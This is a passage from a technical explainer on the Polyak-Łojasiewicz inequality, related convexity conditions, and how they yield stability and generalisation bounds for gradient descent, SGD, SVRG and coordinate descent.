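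The curvature near x = π/2 is −4, the same as at the top of the hill in the earlier example with two valleys. The distance between two runs that start close together near π/2 therefore grows at first by a factor of about 1 + 4η per step, although both runs end at x = 0. The PL inequality guarantees that runs reach a minimum, but not that they stay close together along the way.

### Related conditions

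Many other conditions weaker than strong convexity give linear convergence. In 2026, Karimi and colleagues revised their 2016 ordering of these conditions, with help from Google's Gemini model. The table lists the main chain of conditions for smooth functions, from strongest to weakest. Here w* is the minimiser nearest to w, and each function in the last column satisfies the condition in its row but not the one in the row above.

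| Condition | Requirement for every w | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | ⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ F(w) − F(v) + (μ/2)‖w − v‖² for every v | x² |
| Essential strong convexity | the same, for every v with the same nearest minimiser as w | ½ dist(x, [−1, 1])² |
| Weak strong convexity | the same, for v = w* only | x²/2 − cos x + 1 |
| Restricted secant inequality | ⟨∇F(w), w − w*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − w*‖² | x²(1.3 + sin(½ log x²)) |
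| PL inequality or error bound | ½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − min F), or ‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − w*‖ | r²(1 + ½ sin(θ − 10 log r)), in polar coordinates |
| Quadratic growth | F(w) − min F ≥ (μ/2)‖w − w*‖² | the function with slope x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1) above |

The constant μ may differ from row to row. The 2016 version had the same chain, and the revision's examples show that no two rows are equivalent in general. The revision also relates three newer conditions to the chain. Quasar strong convexity and strong star quasi-convexity are equivalent to the restricted secant inequality. Strong convexity implies strong quasi-convexity, which implies the restricted secant inequality, but strong quasi-convexity and essential strong convexity do not imply each other. For convex functions, all the conditions from weak strong convexity down to quadratic growth are equivalent.

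For the spiral function in the fifth row, which Karimi and colleagues call the "toilet flush", a small gradient descent step from (0.98, −0.20) moves w further from the minimum at the origin. The restricted secant inequality rules this out because it requires the negative gradient to have a component towards the nearest minimiser. Under the PL inequality alone, small gradient descent steps steadily lower the loss but can increase the distance to the minimum.

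If the loss is twice continuously differentiable, the differences between the last two rows disappear close to a minimum. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that the PL inequality, the error bound and quadratic growth are equivalent in this case. Each holds exactly when the minimisers near the minimum form a smooth surface and the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to it.

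### Learning objectives that satisfy it

Every μ-strongly convex function satisfies the PL inequality with the same μ. For any point u, such a function f lies on or above a quadratic with curvature μ that is tangent to it at u. The lowest value of this quadratic is f(u) − ‖∇f(u)‖²/(2μ), so min f is at least this value, and rearranging gives the PL inequality.

Least squares satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition even when the loss is not strongly convex. Let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average squared loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², and let d = w − w*, where w* is a minimiser. The excess loss is ½dᵀHd and the gradient is Hd, so the inequality holds with μ equal to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H. Directions in which the loss is flat contribute to neither side, so the condition can hold with far more parameters than examples. The same reasoning covers any strongly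 convex function of Xw, where X is the matrix whose rows are the examples.

Charles and Papailiopoulos add an activation function σ with slope c₁ for positive inputs and c₂ for negative ones, both positive, as in the leaky ReLU. If g is λ-strongly convex, they find that g(σ(Xw)) satisfies the PL inequality almost everywhere, with μ = λσ_min(X)²·min(c₁, c₂)², where σ_min is the smallest singular value. This result requires linearly independent examples, and therefore at least as many parameters as examples. If the examples are linearly dependent, the inequality can fail. For example, with a single weight w, slopes 1 and 0.1, and two examples, x = 1 with label 1.2 and x = −1 with label 1, the summed squared error has a global minimum of about 1.24 at w = 1.09 and a local minimum of about 1.67 at w = −0.87. The gradient is zero at the local minimum even though the loss is above its global minimum,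 which violates the inequality.

They also study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by ℓ square weight matrices in turn and have no non-linear activation. The summed squared loss satisfies the PL inequality wherever every weight matrix has smallest singular value at least τ, with

μ = ℓτ^(2ℓ−2)/‖(XXᵀ)⁻¹X‖²_F,

where X now has the examples as its columns and ‖·‖_F is the root of the sum of squared entries. The constant shrinks quickly with depth when τ < 1. For τ = 0.5 and ten layers, the numerator is about 0.00004. The theorem also leaves open whether gradient descent stays in that region.

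Logistic regression, a generalised linear model, satisfies the inequality on every bounded set. The inequality fails on the whole space because the slope of the loss log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)) never exceeds ‖x‖, while the loss can grow without limit. Even on a bounded set μ can be very small, because the second derivative of the loss in ⟨w, x⟩ is only about 0.000045 at ⟨w, x⟩ = 10. *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Sontag, 2026) uses a weaker "semiglobal" condition that a standard formulation of logistic regression satisfies. At small heights h above the infimum, this condition requires a slope of order √h, and at larger heights only a positive lower bound that depends on h.

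### Neural networks

The PL inequality can fail even for a neural network with two weights, a and b, and the loss F(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), so ½‖∇F‖² = (a² + b²)F. The inequality therefore holds with constant μ everywhere outside a disc of radius √μ around the origin. At the origin it fails for every μ > 0, because the gradient is zero but the loss is ½, above its minimum of 0. The origin is a saddle, since the loss falls if a and b grow together. Standard networks with several layers also have sub-optimal stationary points, so their training objectives cannot satisfy the inequality globally.

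The good region generalises to wide networks. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, study the PL* condition, which replaces min F_S by zero and has to hold only on some set of parameters:

½‖∇F_S(w)‖² ≥ μF_S(w).

For the squared loss, let r be the vector of the n prediction errors and J the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the n outputs with respect to w. Then F_S = ‖r‖²/(2n) and ∇F_S = Jᵀr/n, so PL* holds at w with μ = λ_min(K)/n, where K = JJᵀ is the n × n tangent kernel and λ_min(K) is its smallest eigenvalue. In the two-weight network, K is the single number a² + b².

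When there are fewer parameters than examples, K always has a zero eigenvalue and PL* never holds. When there are more, Liu and colleagues argue by counting parameters that K should be singular only on a small part of the parameter space. They show that for sufficiently wide networks K changes little in a ball around the random starting point, so λ_min(K) stays positive there. If PL* holds in a ball with a radius of order 1/μ, that ball contains a solution that fits every training example, and gradient descent from the centre converges to it at a linear rate.

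Local convexity could not have given this result, because the solutions of an over-parameterised network usually form a curved surface, which makes the loss non-convex in every neighbourhood of a solution. In the two-weight network, for example, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue where ab is slightly greater than 1.

Measurements on real networks support PL only partly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality*, fitted the relation ‖∇F_S‖ ≥ c(F_S − min F_S)^θ along the path of SGD. PL corresponds to θ = ½, and a larger θ (such as θ = ¾ for the function w⁴) gives slower than linear convergence. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST and two residual networks on CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents lay between ½ and 1 and were often above ½, though the wider residual network came closer to ½ than the narrower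 one. Each fit describes a single training path, and for the residual networks it uses the lowest loss on that path as the minimum.

### How non-convex a PL function can be

Few non-convex functions satisfy the PL inequality globally. Ben Nejma (2025) proves in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity* that if a twice continuously differentiable function on ℝᵈ satisfies the inequality at every point and has a bounded set of minimisers, then it has exactly one minimiser and is strongly convex in a region around it. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had already proved this in a blog post.

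The proof again uses downhill paths, which carry every point of the space continuously to a minimiser and leave the minimisers where they are. The set of minimisers therefore has no gaps or holes. The second derivatives make this set a smooth surface without an edge. A bounded surface with no edge and no holes can only be a single point.

Dropping any of the hypotheses lets in other functions:

- The function ½ dist(x, [0, 1])² has an interval of minimisers, but its curvature jumps from 0 to 1 at the ends.
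- For any smooth g, the function (y − g(x))² satisfies the inequality with μ = 2, and its minimisers form the unbounded curve y = g(x).
- The squared distance to a circle satisfies the inequality except at the centre, where it has a kink. Smoothing the kink creates a stationary point that is not a minimum.

A loss with kinks can have separate valleys and still satisfy a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality adapted to non-differentiable functions. Garrigos (2023), in *Square distance functions are Polyak-Łojasiewicz*, shows that the squared distance to any closed set satisfies such a version, and the set may consist of two points.

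Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, remove the assumption that the minimisers form a bounded set but require derivatives of all orders. Their main theorem applies to ℝᵈ and to other complete spaces that one can shrink continuously to a point. On such a space, every globally PL function F has the form

F(w) = min F + ‖φ(w)‖²,

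where φ is a smooth map with k components whose derivative has rank k at every point, and k is the dimension of the space minus that of the set of minimisers. If that set is a smoothly bent copy of a Euclidean space, a smooth change of coordinates turns F into a plain sum of squares. This is always the case when the set has dimension at most two. From dimension three on, there are exceptions, among them a set shaped like the Whitehead manifold, which one can shrink to a point although it is not a deformed copy of ordinary space. Sontag extends the least-squares form to semiglobal PL functions, including logistic regression.

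The change of coordinates matters for stability because it does not preserve distances. The function x² + 3sin²x becomes y² if we set y to its square root with the sign of x. This change doubles the length of a small interval near x = 0 and multiplies it by about 0.3 near x = 2.2. The ratio of these two factors, squared, is about 46, which is the condition number found above. A PL function can therefore be quadratic after a change of coordinates and still have a large κ in the coordinates that gradient descent uses.

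### Finding the constant

Checking the PL inequality even at a single point requires knowing min F_S. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) suggests that this is why optimisation researchers have not used the condition more. PL* avoids the difficulty by comparing the loss with zero instead of min F_S, which suits models that can fit all their data.

Even when μ is known, it may be too small to be useful. In least squares, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian can be arbitrarily close to zero. Karimi and colleagues credit Francis Bach with the objection that the linear rate can then be worse than the ordinary 1/T rate for convex functions, for any realistic number of steps. If μ/L is 10⁻⁶, for example, the linear rate guarantees only a 0.1% reduction in the error after 1,000 steps. A small μ also weakens the stability bounds, because μ appears in their denominator.

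Like strong convexity, the PL inequality rules out a finite G on the whole space, so stability theorems that use G again require w to stay in a bounded set. Karimi and colleagues' 2016 theorem for SGD assumed both the PL inequality and bounded gradients. Their 2026 version avoids this conflict by replacing the bounded-gradient assumption with a bound on the variance of the stochastic gradients.

A sum of PL functions need not be PL, so checking each example separately is not enough. Suppose every example in S has the loss y² in two parameters x and y, and one replacement example has the loss (y − 2 − sin x)². Both losses satisfy the inequality with μ = 2, and so does F_S. After the replacement, the empirical risk has a stationary point at x = π/2, y = 3/n, where its value is nine times its minimum. Replacing a single example therefore destroys the PL property however large n is, so a stability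 theorem has to assume the property for every training set, with the same μ.

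## Stability of any algorithm that converges under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Charles and Papailiopoulos assume that the empirical risk of every training set satisfies the PL inequality with the same μ. From this they derive a stability bound that depends on the algorithm only through how close it gets to a minimum. To prove it, they first show that replacing one example barely moves the minimisers of the empirical risk, and then add the distance between the trained model and the nearest minimiser.

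### How far the minimisers move

Let S and S′ differ only in the ith example, which is zᵢ in S and zᵢ′ in S′, and let the loss be G-Lipschitz. Take any minimiser ŵ′ of F_S′. The gradient of F_S′ is zero there, so subtracting it from the gradient of F_S changes nothing, and the n − 1 shared examples cancel:

∇F_S(ŵ′) = ∇F_S(ŵ′) − ∇F_S′(ŵ′) = (1/n)[∇f(ŵ′; zᵢ) − ∇f(ŵ′; zᵢ′)].

Each gradient on the right has length at most G, so ‖∇F_S(ŵ′)‖ ≤ 2G/n. The PL inequality implies the error bound ‖∇F_S(w)‖ ≥ μ dist(w), where dist(w) is the distance to the nearest minimiser of F_S. Therefore

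dist(ŵ′) ≤ 2G/(μn),

and moving from ŵ′ to that nearest minimiser changes the loss on any example by at most 2G²/(μn).

This bound, including the constant, is the same as for strongly convex objectives. With G = 1, μ = 0.01 and a million examples, replacing one example changes the gradient by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, moves the minimisers by at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ and changes the loss by at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The argument uses the PL inequality only for F_S, so it applies even to the earlier example in which a replacement destroys the PL property and creates a bad stationary point at x = π/2, y = 3/n. In that example F_S is y², which has μ = 2 and is minimised on the line y = 0. Its gradient at the bad point has length 6/n, so the point must lie within 3/n of the line, and its distance is exactly 3/n. After such a replacement, an algorithm trained on S′ may stop at a point that does not minimise F_S′, which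 is why the full theorem needs the PL inequality for both training sets.

The proof also requires the gradient to be zero at a minimiser. If w is restricted to a bounded set to keep G finite, the minimisers must therefore lie in the set's interior.

### From minimisers to trained models

A real algorithm stops near a minimiser and not at one. Let ŵ be the minimiser of F_S nearest to the trained model A(S), and let ŵ′ be the minimiser of F_S′ nearest to A(S′). The triangle inequality gives

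|f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)| ≤ G‖A(S) − ŵ‖ + G‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ + G‖ŵ′ − A(S′)‖.

The middle term is at most 2G²/(μn) if ŵ is the minimiser of F_S nearest to ŵ′. Charles and Papailiopoulos assume this, but it is guaranteed only when each empirical risk has a single minimiser. The other two terms measure how well the algorithm has converged on each training set. The theorem has a version for each of three ways to measure convergence.

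| What the algorithm guarantees on every training set | Uniform stability, at most |
|---|---|
| distance to the nearest minimiser ≤ r | 2Gr + 2G²/(μn) |
| optimisation error ≤ ε | 2G√(2ε/μ) + 2G²/(μn) |
| gradient norm of the empirical risk ≤ g | 2Gg/μ + 2G²/(μn) |

The version for optimisation error follows from the one for distance because quadratic growth, F_S(w) − min F_S ≥ (μ/2) dist(w)², bounds the distance by √(2ε/μ) when the error is ε. The version for the gradient norm uses the error bound again. For a randomised algorithm such as SGD, the guarantees need only hold on average, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

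The gradient version is the easiest to check in practice because one can compute the gradient of the empirical risk directly. The distance to a minimiser is unobservable, and computing the optimisation error requires knowing min F_S. If training stops once ‖∇F_S‖ ≤ G/n, the uniform stability is at most 4G²/(μn), twice the bound for exact minimisers. One needs μ only to evaluate the bound, not to apply the stopping rule.

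The optimisation error has to be very small before it stops mattering. The term 2G√(2ε/μ) is no larger than 2G²/(μn) only when

ε ≤ G²/(2μn²).

In the case with a million examples, that is 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Single-precision arithmetic cannot resolve differences this small in a loss of order 1.

Charles and Papailiopoulos prove corresponding bounds for pointwise hypothesis stability, with 2G²/(μ(n − 1)) as the last term. They do not need the minimisers to match for this result, and a short calculation shows why. Let S∖i be the training set without zᵢ, let ŵ be any minimiser of F_S, and let v be any minimiser of F_S∖i. The loss on zᵢ is a difference of two sums, nF_S − (n − 1)F_S∖i, so

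f(v; zᵢ) − f(ŵ; zᵢ) = n[F_S(v) − F_S(ŵ)] + (n − 1)[F_S∖i(ŵ) − F_S∖i(v)].

The gradient of F_S at v comes only from zᵢ and has length at most G/n, so the PL inequality bounds F_S(v) − F_S(ŵ) by G²/(2μn²). In the same way, F_S∖i(ŵ) − F_S∖i(v) is at most G²/(2μ(n − 1)²). Multiplying these bounds by n and n − 1 respectively and adding them shows that the losses of v and ŵ on zᵢ differ by at most G²/(μ(n − 1)). This holds however far apart the two minimisers are, though their losses on other examples may differ more.

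Pointwise hypothesis stability gives a weaker guarantee than uniform stability. With a stability constant of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and losses between 0 and 1, it bounds the root mean square of the generalisation gap by 0.035, which is more than a hundred times the bound that uniform stability gives on the average gap.

### Faster convergence gives a better bound

Neither part of the proof uses the path from the starting point to the trained model, so the theorem places no restriction on the step size. It covers constant steps, changing steps and momentum, as long as the algorithm converges. Hardt and colleagues need steps of at most c/t for non-convex losses, which Charles and Papailiopoulos point out can make training exponentially slow.

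Bounds that follow two runs step by step favour stopping early. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) compares the tension between stability and convergence to the trade-off between bias and variance, with the optimisation error as the bias and the stability as the variance. Under the PL inequality, the two can fall together. For gradient descent with η = 1/L and an initial optimisation error of Δ, the bound on the excess risk after T steps is

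(1 − 1/κ)^T Δ + 2G√(2Δ/μ) (1 − 1/κ)^(T/2) + 2G²/(μn).

The first two terms shrink with every step and the last does not depend on T, so training for longer never makes the bound worse.

The bound is very loose early in training, though. Before the first step, the two runs are at the same point, so the stability is zero, but the formula gives 2G√(2Δ/μ), which is 28 for G = Δ = 1 and μ = 0.01. Following the runs step by step gives a better bound at first. If L = 1 and n is a million, it bounds the difference in loss after T steps of gradient descent by 2 × 10⁻⁶ × (2^T − 1), which passes 1 at step 19. The bound based on convergence drops below 1 only after about 670 steps, so in between, neither bound is informative for a loss that lies between 0 and 1. The runs may actually move apart during this time and come together again later, as they can on x² + 3sin²x.

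The theorem gives the same bound for any two algorithms with the same optimisation error. Experiments on deep networks have often found that SGD with small batches generalises better than gradient descent with large ones, and Charles and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their bounds cannot capture such a difference. They construct a loss on which SGD is stable and gradient descent is not, but that loss violates the PL inequality because it has two valleys of different depths.

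### How many steps four algorithms need

A known convergence rate now gives a stability bound with no further work. Charles and Papailiopoulos apply the theorem to gradient descent, SGD and two other methods:

- Randomised coordinate descent changes one randomly chosen parameter at each step. Karimi and colleagues proved that under the PL inequality a step multiplies the expected error by at most 1 − μ/(dL), where d is the number of parameters and L bounds the curvature along each coordinate.
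- Stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG) works in rounds. At the start of a round, it computes the full gradient at the current point, called the snapshot. It then takes m cheap steps along ∇f(w; zᵢ) − ∇f(snapshot; zᵢ) + ∇F_S(snapshot). The subtraction removes most of the random noise when w and the snapshot are both close to a minimiser.

For SVRG with step size η, each round multiplies the error by

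ρ = 1/(μη(1 − 2Lη)m) + 2Lη/(1 − 2Lη).

With η = 1/(10L) and m = 50κ, ρ is ½. The standard proof of this factor requires every single-example loss to be convex. Charles and Papailiopoulos list the factor for PL functions in general, but without that convexity a different analysis is needed. Karimi and colleagues cite two, both by Reddi and colleagues from 2016.

The table gives the number of steps after which the optimisation error is at most G²/(2μn²), so that the stability is at most 4G²/(μn). Here Δ is the initial error and Λ = log(2μn²Δ/G²). The last column contains the paper's counts, rewritten in terms of κ and without constant factors.

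| Algorithm | Error after T steps, at most | Steps needed | Steps in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1 − 1/κ)^T Δ | κΛ | κ log(n/κ) |
| Coordinate descent | (1 − 1/(dκ))^T Δ | dκΛ | dκ log(n/κ) |
| SVRG (T rounds) | ρ^T Δ | Λ/log(1/ρ) | log(n/κ)/log(1/ρ) |
| SGD with steps of about 1/(μt) | LG²/(2μ²T) | κn² | κn |

The counts differ because Charles and Papailiopoulos require an optimisation error of order only G²/(μn). Putting ε = G²/(μn) into their theorem gives a stability of about 2√2·G²/(μ√n), which falls like 1/√n rather than 1/n. Correcting this changes only the logarithm for the three methods that converge at a linear rate, but SGD needs n times as many steps as the paper states.

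Their tables also use L for both the Lipschitz constant and the smoothness constant. L is the Lipschitz constant (G here) in their convergence rate for SGD and the smoothness constant in their rate for gradient descent. These constants can differ a lot. For logistic regression with inputs of length 10, the slope of the loss is at most 10 but its curvature can reach 25. The ratio κ in the step counts has to use the smoothness constant, because μ also measures curvature.

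The next table is for the example with G = L = Δ = 1, μ = 0.01 and a million training examples. One pass means a million single-example gradients, which is one step of gradient descent or a million steps of SGD.

| Optimisation error | Bound on uniform stability | Passes of gradient descent | Passes of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.8 | 460 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.28 | 920 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.028 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
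| 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 1,800 | 500,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0004 | 2,400 | 100,000,000 |

The second row is the accuracy that Charles and Papailiopoulos require. Where its rate applies, SVRG would reach the accuracy in the last row in about 35 rounds, each taking little more computation than one pass over the data. Coordinate descent takes d times as many steps as gradient descent, but if updating one parameter takes 1/d of the computation of a full gradient, the total computation is about the same. It can be much lower when the curvature along single coordinates is smaller than L.

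SGD does badly because its noise doesn't disappear on its own. With a constant step size η, Karimi and colleagues' bound on its error levels off at LG²η/(4μ), so reaching the accuracy in the last row would take a step size of about 2 × 10⁻¹². The theorem allows any step size, but the step size must be small enough for SGD to converge to the required accuracy.

For strongly convex losses, the method of Hardt and colleagues bounds the stability of SGD by 2G²/(μn) after any number of steps. The theorem of Charles and Papailiopoulos, which they describe as recovering this result, does so for SGD only after about κn² steps. When the two runs use the same random indices, most of the noise moves both in the same direction and cancels in the difference between them. A proof that bounds each run's distance from its own minimiser cannot use this cancellation, so it counts the noise twice.

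Even without strong convexity, stopping SGD early is better than running it to convergence unless one can make many passes over the data. In the example, SGD has seen at most 7% of the data after about 71,000 steps. Adding the optimisation error at that point to the earlier stability bound of T/n, which holds for losses between 0 and 1, gives an excess risk of at most 0.14. The bound from the convergence theorem reaches 0.14 only after about 200 passes.

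Lei and Ying improve on these bounds by using the smoothness of the loss in place of the Lipschitz condition.

### Quadratic growth without the PL inequality

Charles and Papailiopoulos also consider losses that satisfy only quadratic growth. The proof above fails for these losses because a small gradient does not imply that a minimiser is close, as the earlier function with slope x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1) shows. For the same reason, their theorem for quadratic growth gives bounds in terms of distance to a minimiser or optimisation error, but not in terms of the gradient norm.

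Function values still give some control. Let ŵ and ŵ′ be matching minimisers of F_S and F_S′, at distance D from each other, and let the loss lie between 0 and c. Because F_S′(ŵ′) ≤ F_S′(ŵ), the shared examples cancel as in the strongly convex proof, and

(μ/2)D² ≤ F_S(ŵ′) − F_S(ŵ) ≤ (1/n)[f(ŵ′; zᵢ) − f(ŵ; zᵢ) + f(ŵ; zᵢ′) − f(ŵ′; zᵢ′)] ≤ 2c/n.

So D is at most 2√(c/(μn)), and the uniform stability of an exact minimiser is at most 2G√(c/(μn)). For c = 1 and the values used above, the stability bound is 0.02, 100 times the bound under the PL inequality. For an algorithm with optimisation error ε, the bound again increases by 2G√(2ε/μ). The version for pointwise hypothesis stability has the same rate but also requires interpolation, meaning the model fits every training example with zero loss.

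Charles and Papailiopoulos remark that quadratic growth allows only a rate of 1/√n, in contrast to the PL inequality. But the slower rate comes from the last step of the proof, which bounds each difference in loss by c even though the loss is G-Lipschitz and the two minimisers are close together. Bounding each difference by GD instead gives

(μ/2)D² ≤ 2GD/n, and so D ≤ 4G/(μn).

The stability is then at most 4G²/(μn), the same order as under the PL inequality. This bound is smaller than 2G√(c/(μn)) whenever either bound is below c, the largest possible loss. If the minimisers match in both directions, adding the corresponding inequality for F_S′, as in the strongly convex proof, recovers 2G²/(μn). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also obtain an excess risk of order 1/n for Lipschitz losses under quadratic growth, without assuming that the minimisers match.

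For Lipschitz losses, then, the PL inequality is not needed to keep the minimisers close together. It matters for the algorithm, because quadratic growth does not stop gradient descent from converging to a stationary point with a high loss, such as x = 2 on that function.

### When μ shrinks as the data grow

The rate 2G²/(μn) falls like 1/n only if μ does not depend on n, but μ often depends on n when a model has enough parameters to fit all its data. Take least squares with linearly independent examples, so that n ≤ d, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. The largest PL constant of the average loss ½(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)² is μ = λ_min(XXᵀ)/n, where λ_min denotes the smallest eigenvalue. The factor 1/n cancels the n in the stability bound, which becomes 2G²/λ_min(XXᵀ).

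This bound is too large to be useful for any such data. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most any of its diagonal entries, so λ_min(XXᵀ) ≤ ‖xᵢ‖² for every i. The Lipschitz constant G must be at least |⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ|·‖xᵢ‖, the length of the gradient on example i. Therefore

2G²/(μn) ≥ 2(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)²,

which is four times the loss on that example, for every permitted w. Since the same μ has to serve for every training set, the inequality covers every example that the data could contain. The bound is thus always larger than the largest possible loss. The one-layer leaky ReLU networks that Charles and Papailiopoulos give as an example of the PL condition also require linearly independent examples, and the same calculation applies to them with the squared loss.

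Their result for deep linear networks does not have this problem, because it allows more examples than input dimensions. If the inputs have variance 1 in each of d directions, and the ℓ weight matrices are square with smallest singular values at least τ, then the PL constant of the average loss is about ℓτ^(2ℓ−2)/d, which stays the same as n grows. The stability bound therefore falls like 1/n, but with ten layers, τ = 0.5, d = 100 and G = 1, it takes about five million examples to bring it down to 1.

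## Faster rates from average stability and smoothness

The bound of Charles and Papailiopoulos contains G, the largest gradient that any example can produce at any permitted w. Near the end of training, most gradients are far smaller than G, and for the squared loss G is infinite unless w stays in a bounded set. Lei and Ying (2021) replace G² with a multiple of the training loss. To do so, they assume smooth rather than Lipschitz losses and bound on-average rather than uniform stability.

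### From the largest gradient to the training loss

Suppose a loss f is L-smooth and never negative. A gradient step of size 1/L lowers it by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L) and cannot take it below zero, so

‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2L f(w).

A nonnegative L-smooth loss satisfies ‖∇ℓ(w; z)‖² ≤ 2Lℓ(w; z), so an example that the model fits well has a small gradient. For the squared loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² with L = ‖x‖², the two sides are equal.

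This inequality is of little use for uniform stability, which must hold for every test example, including those with very large loss. On-average stability involves only examples drawn from the data distribution. The average of f(w; z) over them is an empirical or population risk, and training makes the empirical risk small.

The main theorem of Lei and Ying assumes that the losses are non-negative and L-smooth, that F_S satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ, and that L ≤ nμ/4, or equivalently n ≥ 4κ. For any algorithm A, it then gives

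E[F(A(S)) − min F_S] ≤ 16L·E[min F_S]/(μn) + (2L/μ)·E[F_S(A(S)) − min F_S].

Because E[min F_S] is at most the smallest population risk, the right-hand side also bounds the expected excess risk. The printed theorem has the factor L/(2μ) in front of the optimisation error instead of 2L/μ. The proof uses quadratic growth with the constant 2μ, but the PL inequality implies it only with μ/2. The printed factor is too small, because if every example has the loss (L/2)w², then μ = L and F = F_S, and the printed bound would give F(w) ≤ F(w)/2.

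The new bound can be much smaller than the Lipschitz bound. Take the squared loss with inputs of length 1 and prediction errors of up to 10, so that L = 1 and G = 10, and let μ = 0.01 and n be a million. For an exact minimiser, the Lipschitz bound 2G²/(μn) is 0.02. If the smallest training loss averages 0.05, the new bound is 0.00008. The optimisation error also matters less, because it enters linearly rather than through a square root. An error of 10⁻⁶ adds 0.0002 to the new bound, compared with 0.28 for the term 2G√(2ε/μ) of Charles and Papailiopoulos.

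### The proof

Let S′ be the training set S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example zᵢ′, where i is random. Let ŵ be the minimiser of F_S nearest to A(S), and ŵ′ the minimiser of F_S′ nearest to A(S′). Let m = E[min F_S] and R = E[F(ŵ)], so that R − m is the expected generalisation gap of ŵ.

The algorithm that produced ŵ′ never saw zᵢ, so R is the average of f(ŵ′; zᵢ). The two training sets differ in one example, which gives

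f(ŵ′; zᵢ) = n[F_S(ŵ′) − F_S′(ŵ′)] + f(ŵ′; zᵢ′).

Now take averages. The last term becomes m, because zᵢ′ is a random training example of S′, and F_S′(ŵ′) also becomes m. Therefore

R − m = n·E[F_S(ŵ′) − min F_S].

The gap is n times the suboptimality of one training set's minimiser on the other training set. The distance between ŵ and ŵ′ does not appear, so the proof does not need Charles and Papailiopoulos's assumption that ŵ is the minimiser of F_S nearest to ŵ′.

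By the PL inequality, F_S(ŵ′) − min F_S is at most ‖∇F_S(ŵ′)‖²/(2μ). As before, the shared examples cancel:

∇F_S(ŵ′) = (1/n)[∇f(ŵ′; zᵢ) − ∇f(ŵ′; zᵢ′)].

The inequality ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf bounds the squared length of this vector by (4L/n²)[f(ŵ′; zᵢ) + f(ŵ′; zᵢ′)], which averages to (4L/n²)(R + m). Hence

R − m ≤ (2L/(μn))(R + m).

R now appears on both sides of the inequality. Since L ≤ nμ/4, the factor 2L/(μn) is at most ½, so R ≤ 3m. Substituting this on the right gives R − m ≤ 8Lm/(μn).

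It remains to move from ŵ to the trained model A(S), at distance D. Smoothness of the population risk gives

F(A(S)) − F(ŵ) ≤ ‖∇F(ŵ)‖D + (L/2)D² ≤ ‖∇F(ŵ)‖²/(2L) + LD².

The gradient term is at most F(ŵ) − min F, which averages to no more than R − m. Quadratic growth bounds the average of D² by 2/μ times the expected optimisation error. Adding the bounds gives the theorem, with 16 in place of 8 because R − m appears twice.

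For losses that are Lipschitz but not smooth, the same argument bounds ‖∇F_S(ŵ′)‖ by 2G/n. With the same correction to quadratic growth, Lei and Ying's result is then

E[F(A(S)) − min F_S] ≤ 2G²/(μn) + G√(2ε/μ),

where ε is the expected optimisation error. This is the rate of Charles and Papailiopoulos without matching minimisers, but it holds only on average over training sets.

### Can training for too long do harm?

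Lei and Ying conclude that overfitting never happens under the PL inequality, because the bound only improves as the optimisation error falls. The population risk can still rise during training, though only slightly. Suppose the loss is (L/2)(w − z)², where z is a random number with variance σ². The empirical risk on n training points is lowest at the sample mean, and its PL constant is L for every training set. If gradient descent starts at the true mean, it moves to the sample mean, and the expected population risk rises from Lσ²/2 to (1 + 1/n)Lσ²/2.

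In this example, the gap R − m is exactly 2m/(n − 1), while the proof gives an upper bound of 8m/n. The 1/n rate is therefore tight, and the constant is about four times too large.

To test the prediction, Lei and Ying trained a classifier on IJCNN, a public binary classification dataset. The loss was the squared difference between the label and a logistic function of ⟨w, x⟩. They ran SGD with step sizes 1/(1 + 0.001t) on 80% of the data, measured the error on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 repetitions. The test error kept falling throughout 100 passes over the data.

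The experiment only weakly supports the theorem. The model has one weight per input feature and far more examples than features, so we would not expect much overfitting even without the PL inequality.

Lei and Ying also checked the condition L ≤ nμ/4 on random subsets of the data. For each subset of size n, they divided the largest eigenvalue of (1/n)Σxᵢxᵢᵀ by n times the smallest, and the result has to be at most ¼. It exceeded ¼ for small subsets but fell to about 10⁻³ for large ones. This check is more lenient than the theorem, in which L is the smoothness constant of a single example. With d features and inputs of equal length, that constant can be up to d times the largest eigenvalue, so a value of 10⁻³ is still small enough for up to 250 features.

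### Comparison with the bound from pointwise stability

Lei and Ying compare their theorem with what follows from the pointwise hypothesis stability of Charles and Papailiopoulos. For losses between 0 and M, that route gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)) ≤ √( M²/(nδ) + 24MG²/(μnδ) + (24MG/δ)√(2ε/μ) ).

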